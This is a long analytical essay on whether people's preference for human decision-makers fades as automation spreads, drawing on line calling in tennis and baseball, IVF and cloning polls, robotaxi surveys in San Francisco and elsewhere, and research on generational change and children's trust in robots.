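A tennis line judge decides whether a ball landed in or out. That question has a right answer, and a player can lose a match because of a wrong call. When electronic line calling entered professional tennis in 2006, players used it to appeal calls they doubted, by asking to see the system's reconstruction of the ball's path. The Australian Open replaced all its line judges in 2021, when the pandemic had given tournaments another reason to keep people off the court, and Wimbledon did the same in 2025. The French Open still used line judges that year.

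At the first Wimbledon without line judges, staff mistakenly switched off the electronic line-calling system on part of a court, and it missed calls. Players complained, but the organisers did not bring the line judges back. Players and spectators had already seen the system correct human errors during fifteen years of appeals. Demand for line judges seems to have faded because people saw evidence that the system worked, though habit may also have helped.

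Baseball has only partly automated its umpiring. The umpire behind the plate decides whether a pitch that the batter lets pass went through the strike zone, an area above the plate whose height depends on the batter. In 2026, Major League Baseball introduced an automated system for checking these calls, using the same Hawk-Eye tracking technology used in tennis. According to Baseball Savant's *ABS Dashboard*, only the batter, pitcher or catcher may challenge a call, and a team loses the right to challenge after being wrong twice.

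Three weeks into the season, players had challenged 2.6% of ball and strike calls and won 54% of those challenges, according to CBS Sports' *How the ABS experiment has worked so far in the majors*. The machine had therefore overturned about 1.4% of umpires' calls. *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (Blum, 2026) reports the same success rate for the whole season. This is not the umpires' overall error rate, because players choose which calls to dispute.

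Tampa Bay Rays manager Kevin Cash said in TSN's *What we’ve learned so far about ABS* (2026) that new systems feel "totally normal" two weeks into a season. Passan (2026), in *MLB 2026*, reported general approval in the first week, though some sceptics held out. Many players had already encountered the system during years of minor-league testing. Approval of this arrangement is also weak evidence about whether people would accept a game without umpires' judgement, because fans can enjoy seeing a machine correct a bad call and still want a human to make the first one. Tennis did go from appeals to full automation, but its biggest tournaments took about fifteen years to begin the change.

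### Moral unease about IVF and cloning

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) is a relevant comparison, even though it replaced no human decision-maker, because many people objected to it on moral grounds and people tend to assume that such objections last. In a 1969 Harris poll, a majority of Americans thought that producing babies this way was against God's will. The first IVF baby, Louise Brown, was born in England in July 1978. In a Gallup poll the following month, about 60% of Americans favoured the procedure and 28% opposed it.

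Hardly anyone could have got used to IVF by then, because the only child born from it was a few weeks old. But people had heard that the baby was healthy and her parents were delighted. An objection that looked moral may have rested partly on fear of what would happen, and that fear could fade quickly. Another part of the objection remains, as Gallup reports that Americans now widely regard IVF as acceptable but are divided over destroying the frozen embryos it creates, which 49% call acceptable and 43% call wrong.

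Views of human cloning have changed much less. In 2005, 9% of Americans called it morally acceptable and 87% called it wrong (Gallup, *America*, 2005). In 2012, the figures were 10% and 86% (reprinted in Center for Genetics and Society, *America*, 2012). Gallup found that acceptance had reached 16% in 2018. In May 2026, human cloning still ranked near the bottom of the twenty behaviours in Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors*, alongside extramarital affairs.

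Resistance to human cloning has lasted, but nobody has had a chance to get used to cloned people, because there are none. The poll figures show that twenty years of hearing about an idea need not make it acceptable, but not that an objection would survive twenty years of living with the thing itself. Many countries also ban human cloning. Resistance strong enough to produce a ban prevents experiences that might have weakened it, such as seeing a healthy cloned child. Louise Brown may have changed minds about IVF in this way.

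Animal cloning, by contrast, is real, and Dolly the sheep made it famous in the 1990s. Acceptance of it was 35% in 2005, rose to a record 40% in 2018, and fell to a record low of 27% in 2026. Extrapolating from the first two decades would not have predicted that drop. Acceptance of birth control and gambling also fell sharply that year, so the cause may not have been specific to cloning.

### Genetically modified food and nuclear power

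Genetically modified food seems at first to be a better test of whether exposure makes people more accepting. Americans have been able to buy it since 1994, and most of the maize and soya grown in the United States is now genetically modified. Yet the share of American adults who told the Pew Research Center that such foods were worse for health than others rose from 39% in 2016 to 49% in 2018. Across twenty countries and territories that Pew surveyed in 2019 and 2020, a median of 48% considered them unsafe and 13% safe.

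People had eaten these foods for years without coming to trust them. But most did not know when they were eating them, because the foods look and taste the same as unmodified ones and for a long time American packages did not have to mention the difference. People can hardly get used to a food, or learn that it did them no harm, if they don't know they are eating it. The same may be true of automated decisions. A loan applicant who never learns that a program set her interest rate does not get used to programs setting interest rates. Shoppers also saw little benefit to themselves from modified foods, because the first modified crops mainly helped farmers.

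Public opinion on nuclear power has changed direction more than once. The share of Americans who told Gallup that the country should put more emphasis on it fell from 37% in 2013 to 32% in 2019, then rose to 46% in March 2026 (Gallup, 2026). Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S* reports that on a broader question about using nuclear energy at all, support was a record 62% in 2010, 55% in 2023 and 61% in 2025. Measured support also depends on the pollster. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Energy and Public Opinion*, an industry publication, cites a different series in which three-quarters of Americans were in favour in 2024.

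People are warier of nuclear power when the plant would be near home. In 2001, 34% of Americans favoured building one in their area and 63% opposed it. By 2026, 45% were in favour and 53% opposed. Familiarity probably doesn't explain the rise in support, since the country built very few reactors in between and people increasingly wanted cheap, low-carbon electricity. Older Americans, who have lived with nuclear power longest, are also less supportive than younger ones. In 2026, 39% of those aged 55 and over favoured a local plant, against 50% of those under 35, according to Gallup. Many of the older group remember the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

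### A law that keeps a human at the petrol pump

New Jersey has barred drivers from pumping their own petrol since 1949. Self-service became normal almost everywhere else in the United States, but in a 2022 Rutgers-Eagleton poll, 73% of New Jersey residents still preferred to have someone fill the tank for them. They probably learned this preference by growing up with attendants, whom the law kept in place.

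A rule can therefore sustain a preference for a human long after customers elsewhere have lost it. Voters who like gas station attendants also give politicians a reason to keep the rule. The preference is for service, since the attendant decides nothing important, and it resembles that of the loan applicant who only wants a person to talk to. It is also unclear how much drivers would pay for an attendant, because every station must employ them and no driver sees a separate price. Oregon relaxed a similar rule in 2023, letting stations offer both self-service and attended pumps. If stations there charged different prices for the two, drivers' choices would show how much of the preference remains when an attendant costs extra.

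### How far the comparison reaches

Where resistance faded, people could usually see that the new arrangement worked. The lift arrived at the right floor, the replay showed where the ball had landed, and the baby was healthy. People who eat modified food or live near a reactor cannot see that they have avoided a harm that might take years to appear, and a rejected borrower cannot see whether the credit score was right. If this explains the difference, many people will come to accept AI that reads parking signs or sorts post, but will stay uneasy for longer about AI that decides on parole, because nobody can check what would have happened under the other decision.

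Resistance also seems to last longer when people object to the act itself rather than to how well someone does it. Better cloning would not satisfy a person who thinks nobody should clone humans. If people want a human judge for such moral reasons, the history of lifts is a poor guide to what they will do. But IVF is a reason not to take these objections at face value, because people may not know which of their reasons they would still hold after seeing a good result.

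Most of the technologies that people cite as precedents took over narrow tasks that did not involve judging people, such as operating a lift or calling whether a ball was out. Credit scoring is the only case here in which a machine took over judgement of people, and it is the one where acceptance is hardest to find among those affected. A single case is weak evidence. Lenders chose scoring for their own reasons, and most applicants never had the option of paying more for a human decision, so surveys of their comfort with scoring cannot show what they would have chosen.

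The choice of examples is also a problem. People tell the story of the driverless lift because it ended in success, and Henn told it when carmakers were hoping for the same result with driverless cars. Suppose machines threatened a human role in 100 trades, and customers' resistance faded in 30 and lasted in 70. If writers retold 24 of the first group and only 7 of the second, a reader who knew just those stories would think that resistance fades 77% of the time, when the true figure is 30%. The best-known cases of lasting resistance are unusual too, because they caused loud public arguments, and few people remember the machines that customers quietly declined to use.

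Even an unbiased set of this size would prove little. Resistance fairly clearly faded for lifts, tennis and IVF, and lasted for cloning, modified food and nuclear power. If a coin toss decided whether each of these six cases had some feature unrelated to resistance, the feature would have a 1 in 32 chance of separating the two groups perfectly. A researcher who checked twenty such features would have a 47% chance of finding at least one that did. Visible results and a narrow task are sensible explanations, but a historian with these six cases could have found others that fit equally well.

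A better study would start from a list made before the outcome was known. The economist James Bessen did this for jobs, using the 270 occupations in the 1950 American census. Quartz reports that automation had since eliminated only one of them, the lift operator. The favourite example of people accepting a machine is therefore a very unusual case. But Bessen counted occupations, and an occupation can survive while machines take over many of its decisions, as happened to loan officers. A similar study of control preferences would need to list decisions, and record both what people wanted and whether they could still get a human to decide.

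## What repeated surveys show as automated systems spread

Nobody surveyed lift passengers year after year about whether they still wanted an operator, but pollsters began asking Americans about driverless cars before most of them could ride in one, and have kept asking as the cars spread. Companies launched driverless taxis, or robotaxis, in some cities years before others, so researchers can compare people who see the cars every day with people who only read about them. Those cities still have taxis with human drivers, so most people who want a driver can have one.

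Most of the survey questions are about fear of driverless cars, comfort with them, or whether cities should allow them. The answers depend only partly on a preference for human control. Someone may fear a driverless car only because she thinks it will crash, which is a belief about performance. Someone else may be happy for other people to use robotaxis but want a human driver herself.

### Fear of riding in a driverless car

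The American Automobile Association (AAA) has asked since 2016 whether people would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car. About 75% said yes that year and 78% in early 2017, which AAA described as no change (Gajanan, 2017, *Majority of Americans Fear Riding in Self-Driving Cars, Poll Finds*). The share fell to 63% in December 2017 but had risen to 73% by April 2018 (Korosec, 2018, *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn*).

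An Uber test car had killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, a few weeks before the April survey. The crash probably explains part of the rise, since ten points is a large change for samples of about 1,000 people. But fear had been even higher in early 2017, before the crash, so the December figure may have been unusually low. Fear also stayed high in the next survey, at 71%, as reported by Insurance Journal (2019).

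The share of AAA's respondents who were afraid of self-driving cars had fallen to 55% by 2022, then jumped to 68% in January 2023. Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars* reports that AAA's head of automotive research had not expected such a big change and suggested that the cause was crashes by drivers who relied too heavily on driver-assistance systems. AAA did not report what respondents had heard about such crashes, so this explanation is a guess. The best-known robotaxi accident of 2023, in which a car run by General Motors' subsidiary Cruise dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, cannot be the reason because it happened in October, nine months after the survey.

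In AAA's surveys, the share of Americans afraid of autonomous vehicles was 66% in 2024, according to Telematics Wire's *Most Americans remain skeptical of autonomous vehicles*, and 61% in January 2025. Each survey has a margin of error of more than four points, so the drop could be due to chance. AAA does not appear to have published a 2026 figure.

Trust did not necessarily rise when fear fell, because people could also say they were unsure. The table combines figures from Korosec and Telematics Wire with figures for later years from Kelley Blue Book and InsideEVs. The unsure figure for 2022 and the trust figure for 2024 each match 100% minus the other two answers.

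| Survey | Afraid | Unsure | Would trust the car | Afraid, among those not unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | 73% | 7% | 20% | 78% |
| 2022 | 55% | 30% | 15% | 79% |
| 2024 | 66% | 25% | 9% | 88% |
| January 2025 | 61% | 26% | 13% | 82% |

Between 2018 and 2022, the share of AAA's respondents who were afraid to ride in a driverless car fell by 18 points, but the share who trusted the cars also fell, and more people were unsure. Among people who gave a definite answer, the share who were afraid hardly changed. Some of the growth in uncertainty may come from the survey method, because recent respondents mostly answer online, where they can pick "unsure" without saying it to an interviewer. Whether or not it does, the series gives little sign that Americans as a whole have got used to the idea of riding in a driverless car.

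### Knowing more without wanting it more

Americans know more about self-driving cars than they did, but they are barely more confident in them. JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026) reports that 58% of vehicle owners could correctly identify full automation in 2026, up from 43% in 2024. The company's index of confidence in such cars, on a 100-point scale, was 37 in 2023 and 39 in both 2024 and 2026. UPI's *Gallup* reports that the share of Americans who thought driverless cars would be common within five years rose from 19% in 2018 to 31% in October 2025, while the share who considered them the safest option fell from 18% to 13%.

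Americans have become somewhat more optimistic about the safety of driverless cars, according to the polling company YouGov. In its May 2026 survey, *Driverless Cars* (2026), 28% expected the cars to be good for road safety and 32% expected them to be bad for it, compared with 19% and 39% in an earlier YouGov survey. But support for driverless taxis in people's own city was 31% in May 2026, almost the same as the 32% in a different earlier YouGov survey. If support depended only on beliefs about safety, it would probably have risen too.

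Willingness to ride may have failed to rise because most people still think driverless cars are more dangerous than human drivers. In the May survey, 65% said that a car driven by an average person was currently safer to ride in, and 7% chose the driverless car. The machine's advantage *b* is therefore probably negative for most respondents. They would choose a human driver even if *c*, the amount they would give up to have one, were zero, so their preference for human control could disappear without changing their answers about whether they would ride.

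These surveys are limited in what they can show about habituation, because a question about riding in a driverless car measures preference for control only when people believe the car drives at least as well as a person. Opinion was much closer when YouGov asked about 50 years from now, with 34% expecting the human-driven car to be safer and 30% the driverless one.

### Trains, robotaxis and cars that leave the driver in charge

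Acceptance of one kind of automation can grow while acceptance of another shrinks. *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2026) reports annual surveys, each of roughly 2,000 drivers who said they had at least some understanding of vehicle automation. Comfort with fully automated trains and subways rose over the period, while comfort with robotaxis, driverless buses and fully automated private cars fell.

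A growing dislike of automation in general would not produce this pattern. Passengers have never steered trains, and trains are more predictable because they run on rails. The foundation suggests that news coverage of robotaxis passing stopped school buses or driving through police scenes may have hurt the robotaxis' reputation. The foundation did not test this, but the explanation fits the pattern because the coverage was about road vehicles, not trains.

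The foundation also asked which level of automation drivers would be most comfortable owning if cost did not matter. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must stay in charge. At Level 4, it drives itself in some conditions without needing the driver's attention, and at Level 5 it does so everywhere. Preference for Level 2 rose, as did trust in it, while trust in Levels 4 and 5 fell. The level that gained acceptance leaves drivers in control, and many have probably used it, because most newer cars now have Level 2 features.

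Most of the foundation's evidence compares different people in different years, but 316 drivers answered in 2019 or 2020 and again in 2024 or 2025, showing whether individuals changed their minds. Of those who first preferred Level 4 or 5, about 57% later chose a lower level. This figure exaggerates the change because people near the top of a scale have little room to move up, and some people answer the same question differently from one day to the next.

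If inconsistent answers were the only cause, however, about as many people should have moved into the top two levels as out of them. The foundation's percentages imply that 54 people left those levels and 27 joined, which reduced the number preferring them from 107 to 80, or from 34% to 25%. The drivers were also about five years older by then, and older drivers tend to prefer Level 2. The 316 drivers are not a nationally representative sample, and the full yearly samples show no significant trend in preference for Level 4 or 5. Still, fewer of these drivers preferred a self-driving car after five more years to get used to the idea.

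### San Francisco

Opinion moved the other way in San Francisco, where driverless taxis from Alphabet's company Waymo have become a common sight. The local advocacy group GrowSF asked voters whether the city should allow fully driverless vehicles to carry passengers. Its *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025) reports that support rose from 44% in September 2023 to 67% in July 2025, while opposition fell from 51% to 29%. The second survey had 802 respondents and a margin of error of 3.5 points, so chance cannot explain the change.

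GrowSF's *Everybody loves Waymo* (2025) attributes the change partly to habit, arguing that people accept a new technology "as they get used to it". It also credits Waymo's safety record, citing research covering 56 million miles in which the cars had 92% fewer crashes with pedestrians than human drivers. GrowSF's two surveys cannot separate the effect of habit from that of updated beliefs about safety.

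When GrowSF asked supporters for their reasons, 30% said the cars were safer than human driving, another 16% said they were safer than ride-shares, and 12% called them the way of the future. This only slightly favours belief updating, because a voter who has simply stopped noticing the cars is unlikely to give that as a reason for supporting them and may well say that they seem safe. GrowSF also asked only those who supported the cars in 2025, some of whom had supported them all along.

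Cruise's departure could also explain the rise in support. At the time of the first survey, both Cruise and Waymo were running driverless taxis in San Francisco, and GrowSF says that incidents involving Cruise had fed scepticism. California suspended Cruise's permits after the October 2023 accident, and its robotaxis never returned to service in the city. Voters in 2023 were therefore judging two companies, while voters in 2025 were mainly judging Waymo, which had the better reputation. If part of the opposition had been to Cruise, it could have vanished within months without any habituation. A survey from early 2024 would have helped separate the two explanations, because Cruise's departure should have raised support quickly and habituation should have raised it gradually.

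The rise looks real, since a newspaper with no campaign to run found similar opinions. The San Francisco Chronicle polled 1,077 registered voters in 2026 and reported, in an article republished by Mass Transit, that 42% considered self-driving cars a good thing, 18% reacted negatively and 39% had mixed feelings. GrowSF had offered no mixed option, but among people who took a side, about 70% were favourable in both polls. By the time of the Chronicle poll, hundreds of Waymo cars had stalled in intersections during a power cut in December, and the company had recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles after one drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio. Support apparently survived these failures, although the large group with mixed feelings suggests that some of it is lukewarm.

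Both polls measure approval of the service, and a voter can approve of it and never use it.

### Cities with and without Waymo

Residents of cities with robotaxis view them more favourably than people elsewhere, as we would expect if exposure makes people more accepting. Kothari, in *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis*, describes a survey of more than 3,000 consumers by the Electric Vehicle Intelligence Report, a market research group. In areas that Waymo served, 52% thought robotaxis should be legal, compared with 34% elsewhere. In the same areas, 30% of parents were willing to let their children ride in one, compared with 12% elsewhere.

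Waymo chooses large, dense cities, though, where people may have been more open to the technology from the start. The YouGov survey that put national support for driverless taxis at 32% found support of 40% among city residents, 29% in suburbs and 24% in rural areas. These figures differ by up to 16 points without accounting for whether respondents had robotaxis nearby. The 18-point gap in Kothari's figures could therefore mostly reflect a difference between cities and other places.

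Comparing cities removes some of this problem. In a June 2026 poll of three Texan cities, 36% of respondents in Austin considered driverless vehicles safe, compared with 25% in Dallas and 22% in Houston, according to FOX 4's *Poll* (2026). Kothari's list of cities with Waymo in January 2026 included Austin but not the other two. But Austin is also a younger city with a large technology industry, and even there most respondents did not consider the vehicles safe.

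Los Angeles shows that San Francisco's results may not hold elsewhere. Researchers at the University of Southern California surveyed 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County between February and May 2026, when Waymo was already operating there. Only 9% considered driverless cars safe from crashes, the lowest rating for any form of transport in the survey, according to MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026). Residents did see an advantage in having no driver, with 23% rating the cars safe from harassment or crime, compared with 17% for Uber and Lyft. The county is huge, and only 5% of respondents had used a robotaxi in the past year, so many of them may rarely see one. San Francisco may also be unusual.

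Waymo's expansion gives researchers a chance to run a better study. Kothari reports that the company planned to enter eleven new cities in 2026. Researchers could survey people in those cities before the launch and a year after it, and do the same in similar cities that are still waiting. If support rose, for example, from 34% to 45% where the cars arrived and from 34% to 38% where they did not, the arrival would probably account for seven points of the change. The researchers would still have to ask about safety, because when the cars arrive, residents get evidence of how safe they are as well as becoming familiar with them.

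### After California's freeway ban

California barred Waymo from its freeways in November 2026, after three of the company's cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 on 5 November, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026). Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). No pollster appears to have published a survey of opinion since the ban. The last national report on opinion, *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* (Broderick, 2026), came out in October and described opinion as improving.

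A new poll could show how much of San Francisco's support depends on beliefs about safety. The ban was bad news about the cars' performance, but residents kept seeing Waymo's cars on city streets. If GrowSF repeated its question with about 800 people, it could detect a fall in support of five points or more. A large fall would mean that familiarity had not made people indifferent to how well the cars drive.

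If support held up in San Francisco but fell in cities without robotaxis, the result would be harder to interpret. San Francisco residents might be used to the cars, or they might have seen so many safe trips that three mistakes hardly changed their estimate of how safe the cars are.

### Robots and AI in general

Opinion about other automated systems has often worsened as they have spread. Gnambs and Appel (2019), in *Are robots becoming unpopular?*, analysed European Union opinion surveys from 2012 to 2017, with 80,396 respondents in 27 countries. Overall, views of robots worsened by 0.21 standard deviations. If opinions follow a bell curve, the average European in 2017 was less favourable than about 58% of Europeans had been in 2012.

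The change in opinion depended on what the robot was used for. Views of robots at work worsened by 0.30, while views of robots in surgery improved by 0.09. If Europeans had been getting used to robots in general, opinion should have improved in both cases. Workers may have seen robots as a threat to their jobs, whereas patients could hope for a better operation. Respondents might also have pictured a surgeon controlling the robot, in which case their approval is weak evidence that they would let a machine decide.

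*Adopting AI* (Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues, 2023) also found declining support in the United States, using surveys from 2018 and 2020 on self-driving vehicles, automated surgery, autonomous weapons and automated cyber defence. Support for most of these fell over the two years. Yet people who knew more about AI were more supportive of every use except weapons, and people who had used ride-hailing apps were more positive about driverless vehicles. Familiarity with AI may therefore make people more willing to delegate, but respondents were less supportive when the technology would take over a task they were used to doing themselves, such as driving.

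Researchers at the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG found a similar fall in trust over a later period. They compared answers from 17 countries in 2022 with answers from the same countries in a study published in 2025. People had become less trusting of AI and more worried about it, although many more of them were using it. But the first survey took place just before the release of ChatGPT. People answering in 2022 might have been thinking of film recommendations, while those answering later might have been thinking of systems that write essays and could do part of their jobs. Someone could have got used to everything they called AI in 2022 and still have given a more worried answer in the second survey, because the term now covered more.

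### How users can be favourable while average opinion falls

Average opinion of a technology can worsen even as more people use it and its users like it more than others do, as robotaxis illustrate. In February and March 2026, researchers at Arizona State University surveyed 8,567 American adults, of whom about 7% had ridden in a driverless car. Batur and Pendyala report in *America meets the self-driving car* that 72% of those riders would feel comfortable riding alone in one, compared with 21% of everyone else. Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026) also found past riders more comfortable than others.

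In a group of 100 adults with these proportions, seven have ridden in a robotaxi, and five of them are comfortable with it. About 20 of the other 93 are also comfortable, for a total of 25. Suppose eight of those 20 then try a robotaxi and feel the same as before. There are now 15 riders, 13 of them comfortable, and 85 non-riders, 12 of them comfortable. Nobody has changed their mind and the total is still 25, but comfort has risen from about 71% to 87% among riders and fallen from about 22% to 14% among non-riders.

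Then a widely reported crash makes four of the remaining 12 comfortable non-riders uneasy. Only 21 of the 100 adults are now comfortable, down from 25, although the number of riders has doubled and nearly all of them are happy. Non-users far outnumber users, so a small change in non-users' opinions can outweigh everything users learn.

In this example, riding had no effect on anyone's opinion. The real gap in opinion between riders and others could also be due largely to who chooses to ride. Batur and Pendyala found that 18.1% of people with graduate degrees had ridden, compared with 3.1% of those with some college education or an associate degree. The figure was 12.8% among 25- to 44-year-olds and 1.1% among those aged 65 and over. The gap in opinion is so wide that experience may well have some effect too, but to measure it researchers would need to offer free rides to a random half of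 a group and then compare the two halves.

People can also become more willing to use something while thinking less of it. YouGov, which tracks what Americans think of companies, reports in *Tracking Waymo's appeal* that the general impression of Waymo worsened in 2026 while more people considered using it. Waymo may have become available to more people, or more useful to them.

### Questions about who should decide

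Few surveys repeat a question about control itself. The AAA Foundation's question about levels of automation is one of the closest, because the levels differ in how much the driver still has to do. The foundation also asked drivers how worried they were about a lack of control. For Level 2, where drivers never fully lose control, that worry declined along with every other worry, and by 2025 about a third of drivers were very or extremely concerned. For higher levels, most worries showed no clear trend.

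Batur and Pendyala asked about control more directly, though in a single survey. Three in four Americans wanted to be able to take manual control of a driverless car if something went wrong. People who had ridden in one were just as likely to want this as people who had not, even though they were about three times as likely to trust AI-powered transport. The lack of any difference is more striking because one would expect the first riders to be the people who care least about having a steering wheel. Apparently, people can trust the technology more and still want control. However, the question was about something going wrong, and even people who are happy to delegate every ordinary trip may want to be able to intervene in an emergency. A few rides also may not show how ten years of commuting would affect this preference.

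To measure the control premium, a pollster has to remove differences in performance from the choice. In August 2025, YouGov asked 1,002 American adults which taxi they would take if cost and convenience were equal, and 78% chose the one with a human driver, while 9% chose the driverless one. Respondents could still assume that the human drove more safely. In March 2026, the Electric Vehicle Intelligence Report asked 2,081 consumers to imagine a robotaxi that was completely safe and cost $5 less, according to Techyes. Only 19% would take it, and 48% would still pay for a human driver.

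The answers of nearly half of these people imply that they value having a human driver at more than $5 a trip, though the money was hypothetical. Their reasons may also have had nothing to do with who makes the decisions on the road. Some probably did not believe the car would be perfectly safe, and others may have wanted help with their luggage or been thinking of drivers' wages. In YouGov's May 2026 survey, 59% named job losses among the disadvantages of driverless taxis and 49% named the lack of human assistance.

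Real choices would be better evidence than survey answers. In Austin and Atlanta, Uber sends some passengers a Waymo car and lets them ask for a human driver instead. If Uber also varied the discount for accepting the Waymo, its records would show how much money passengers give up to have a human driver, and whether the same passengers give up less after their fiftieth ride than after their first.

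## How generational replacement works and what younger people now think

Even if no passenger ever got used to robotaxis, cohort replacement could reduce demand for human drivers. That would happen only if people coming of age want human control less than the people who die, and continue to want it less as they get older. If 25-year-olds are relaxed about automated decisions now but want human control as much as today's 65-year-olds do by the time they reach that age, average demand will stay the same.

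### Why one survey cannot show a generational change

Suppose that in a 2026 survey, 50% of 25-year-olds, 60% of 45-year-olds and 70% of 65-year-olds want a human to decide on their loan applications. People may want this more as they get older (an age effect), or people born earlier may always have wanted it more (a cohort effect). One survey cannot separate the two, because everyone who is 25 in 2026 was born around 2001, and the survey has no 25-year-olds from other generations to compare them with.

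Repeating the survey may not show whether age or birth year explains the differences. Suppose researchers get the same three percentages in 2046. Ageing alone could explain this, if each year of age adds half a point. But the figures would be the same if age had no effect, each later birth year lowered the share by half a point, and events raised it by half a point a year for everyone. In that case, events would have raised the share among people born in 2001 from 50% to 60%, and people born in 2021 would be ten points below them, at 50%.

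The same ambiguity affects any steady trend. Let *A* be the effect of being a year older, *C* the effect of being born a year later, and *P* the effect of one more calendar year. Adding any number to both *A* and *C* and subtracting it from *P* leaves every prediction unchanged, because age plus birth year minus survey year is always zero. But the explanations would lead to different forecasts if events stopped pushing opinion up after 2046. The average would then stay level if ageing was the cause, and fall if birth year was.

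Following the same people does not solve the problem, because they all get a year older every year. Researchers must either make an assumption, such as that ageing has no effect, or find people of the same age whose childhoods differed. They could compare 20-year-olds in 2045 from cities where robotaxis arrived in 2025 with 20-year-olds from similar cities where they arrived in 2035. Sudden changes are easier to interpret. If opinion jumps in every age group within a year, the cause must be a period effect, because people age only one year in that time and few die or come of age.

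### Whether people settle their views when young

According to the *formative-years hypothesis*, people form their attitudes in childhood and early adulthood and change them little afterwards. If this is true of the preference for human control, someone who grew up with human loan officers will still want one at seventy.

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, tested how settled adults' views are. They used the General Social Survey, which between 2006 and 2014 asked groups of American adults the same questions three times, two years apart. Suppose a woman rates her agreement with a statement as 4 out of 5 the first time and 2 the second. If she has changed her mind, the best guess for her third answer is 2. If she has a settled view and her answers vary around it, the best guess is the average, 3. For each of 183 questions and scales,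 Kiley and Vaisey therefore measured whether people's second answers predicted their third answers better than their first answers did.

They found no sign of lasting change in the answers to 75 of the 183 questions, about 40%, and such change was rare on most of the others. One question was whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion if she became pregnant through rape. Of 2,259 people, 257 gave a different answer the second time. If all 257 had only been wavering, about 129 should have repeated the new answer the third time, but 147 did. The extra 18 people are less than 1% of the sample.

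On 22 questions, lasting change depended on age. Older people changed more on eight of these and younger people on 14. For example, answers about whether people can be trusted showed lasting change only up to about age 30. This fits the formative-years hypothesis, but most questions showed no such pattern, and people may have settled many of their views before 18, the survey's minimum age.

Kiley and Vaisey's method compares people with one another, so it does not detect a shift that moves everyone the same way. It would have missed habituation if all Americans had become slightly more comfortable with automated decisions every year.

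AI also resembles the exceptions they found. Americans did change their minds about gay rights, an issue politicians were arguing about at the time, while views on legalising marijuana changed mainly through cohort replacement. People's answers also changed when what they were judging changed, as with confidence in the executive branch after a new president took office. AI is constantly in the news, and the word refers to different systems from one year to the next. Views about it may therefore be less settled than views about abortion.

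Four years may also be too short to capture the events that change people's attitudes. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) uses six longer-running panels and allows for both early imprinting and later change. It points to growing evidence that attitudes shift after major life transitions. A serious illness, for example, might change the view of someone who had never cared whether a doctor or a program made the diagnosis.

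### Growing up with a different idea of normal

Children could come to care less whether a human makes decisions, without anyone persuading them, because they take automated decisions for granted. The psychologist Peter Kahn describes a similar process in how people see nature in *Environmental Generational Amnesia* (2026). He argues that each generation takes the natural world of its childhood as normal, so as the environment deteriorates, each accepts a poorer one without noticing what it has lost.

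The idea grew out of interviews with 72 black children in the first, third and fifth grades in inner-city Houston. Kahn recalls in *Environmental Amnesia* that two-thirds said they knew about air and water pollution, and they could often explain it well. But they showed much less awareness that their own city was polluted. In an interview for BrainFacts' *Ask a Neuroscientist*, Kahn calls Houston the most polluted city in the United States.

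These interviews are weak evidence of generational amnesia. A seven-year-old who thinks Houston's air is clean may have a false belief about Houston rather than a low standard for air. To show that standards have slipped, researchers would need people from different generations to judge the same conditions. Kahn's own research group acknowledges in Nature and Health's *Reflections on: The Importance of Children Interacting with Big Nature* that the research is still limited, though it considers the findings consistent across environments and cultures.

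If the same thing happened with automated decisions, a borrower who had never heard of loan officers would have no reason to ask for one. She might still choose one if offered, in which case her lack of interest would be an adaptive preference. Growing up with human service can also preserve a preference for it, as with New Jersey's petrol station attendants.

Today's children are not yet in that borrower's position. They still have human teachers, doctors and referees, so their idea of normal includes people making decisions. Adults are also discussing the change with them as it happens, whereas children in Houston may have had no one to tell them what cleaner air was like. Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026) reports that 59% of American school pupils surveyed had talked to their parents about AI, and 79% of those had discussed the risks of relying on it too much.

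### Whether young children trust people or machines more

Experiments suggest that the youngest children sometimes favour humans, but that by about five, children mostly judge a source by its accuracy. Researchers in Singapore showed three- to five-year-olds a human and a robot that gave either accurate or inaccurate information. According to Asia Research News' *Robots versus humans*, the younger children were more likely to accept new information from an inaccurate human than from an inaccurate robot, while the older ones were not. *Preschoolers and competent robot* (Huang, 2023) summarises an experiment in which five-year-olds preferred to learn from a competent robot rather than an incompetent human, while three-year-olds had no preference. It made no difference whether the robot looked like a person or a truck.

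Stower, Kappas and Sommer showed 111 children aged three to six videos of a human and a robot naming objects. When both had been reliable, the children tended to believe the robot rather than the human. PsyPost's *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans* raises the possibility that they just found the robot exciting, and points out that they watched videos rather than meeting a real robot.

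School may make children more demanding. In *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults* (Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues, 2024), 168 children aged four to seven and 168 adults played a word-guessing game with a human or robot partner, whose first four suggestions were right and next four wrong. The older children trusted their partner less than the younger children or the adults did, and became even more sceptical after the errors. They trusted a robot for longer if it apologised for its mistake, but a human's apology had no such effect. Flanagan and colleagues suggest that children starting formal lessons may treat educational technology differently from younger children, who use technology more for fun.

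Teenagers may be more discerning still. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026), pupils built their own chatbots. Those aged 10 to 13 trusted them more than the quality of the designs justified, while trust among those aged 14 to 18 was more conditional and followed quality more closely. The two groups also had different lessons in different settings, so age may not explain the difference.

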